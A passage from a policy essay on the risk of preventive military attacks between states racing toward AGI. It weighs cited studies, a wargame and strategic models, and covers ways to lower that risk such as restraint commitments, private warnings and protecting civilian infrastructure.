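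### How likely rivals are to attack

Research on the AI race is mixed on how often these pressures would lead to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely overall. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the country that is behind may be in the most danger while it builds its protection, because a leader that already had AGI could strike before its rival's program became safe from attack.

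In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game shows how players reason when they feel they are losing, but not how often real governments would take the same risk.

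Root's simplest model also predicts a bad result. The economy grows most if the United States and China cooperate, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable.

Kreps and colleagues disagree about where the danger comes from. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and argues that faster and more transparent development could be safer. Disclosing resilience would do little to end this uncertainty, because a rival would learn how much of a program would survive, not how advanced it is. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. An honest government could then bluff by accident, if it advertised protection that its companies had never properly installed.

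James Fearon is more optimistic. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he does not expect AI to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He adds that if each side could hack the other's military systems, neither could be confident that a complex operation would work, which might discourage both from attacking. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another Perry World House paper, similarly argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate.

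These arguments help only if leaders believe them. The newsletter Import AI, summarizing a later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, said that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He concedes that the American government has less influence over such beliefs than companies that want to impress investors do. He also notes that China might prefer to follow closely behind the United States and put American discoveries to better use, in which case it would have little reason to attack.

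### Making disclosure less dangerous

*Finishing the protection before revealing it* avoids prompting a rival to attack while the protection is incomplete. This works best for protection that is quick to set up and hard to see, such as extra copies of model weights, but badly for a tunnel whose construction satellites can watch for years. Even if the owner keeps the secret, a rival may attack on suspicion alone, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

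In the construction example, suppose a rival is 80 percent sure that a program is dangerous. Striking now gains it 0.14. Waiting would gain it 0.24 if the program stayed exposed, but nothing if the owner was secretly building protection that would be ready in time. The rival should attack now if it thinks the probability of secret building is above 42 percent. A government with a reputation for secrecy could therefore provoke an attack even if it has announced nothing and has not started construction.

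*Limits on how a state will use AI* address the rival's fear directly. In the example with announced tunnels, a rival attacks if it is 70 percent sure the program is dangerous, but not if it is only 60 percent sure. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent an attack during the construction period. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals in this way. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, using hardware to prevent AI from having certain capabilities, and setting rules for how the government uses powerful systems.

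But a rival can't easily check such limits, and the owner can reverse many of them. Writing new instructions for a model takes far less time than digging a tunnel, so the owner could drop its restraint once the protection was complete. Limits built into hardware would be harder to remove. In their paper for the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. Outsiders could then monitor military uses without inspecting everything else.

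Rivals can also make such signals more informative. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state responds to a rising one with limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This evidence can be convincing enough to prevent war even during a large shift in power. If the model applies to AI, both sides might be safer if the rival restricted chip exports while the AI program's owner observed limits on use than if the rival either trusted the owner completely or prepared to bomb the program. The model gives less reason for hope when the two sides already know that their goals conflict.

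*Warning a rival privately* gives its officials a chance to ask questions before their leaders come under public pressure to respond. This would be especially useful before a drill, because a government that suddenly shut down its main campuses and moved their work elsewhere might appear to be preparing for war. AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*), so the two governments could at least raise such warnings in their existing talks. However, a private message is no more believable than a public boast, and if the protection is unfinished, it still gives the rival a deadline for attacking. A private warning is therefore most useful for explaining a demonstration that the rival will soon be able to see for itself.

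*Protecting civilian services before frontier training* looks like the safest of these measures. It makes an attack on the power grid or hospitals less damaging, so a rival would gain less by switching to those targets once the owner protects its data centers. Because the training campuses stay exposed for now, the rival doesn't have to fear losing its ability to interfere. Mazarr's plan for resilience includes disaster recovery and practice at running essential systems in a degraded state. Both would also help after an accident or a terrorist attack, whatever China or the United States did.

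A government could start with backup power and emergency procedures, which do not speed up a training run, and delay building large protected computing halls until it had agreed with its rival on how much capacity they could hold. This order would leave the owner's most valuable AI work vulnerable longest. Private companies own much of what the government would need to protect, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they see the need.
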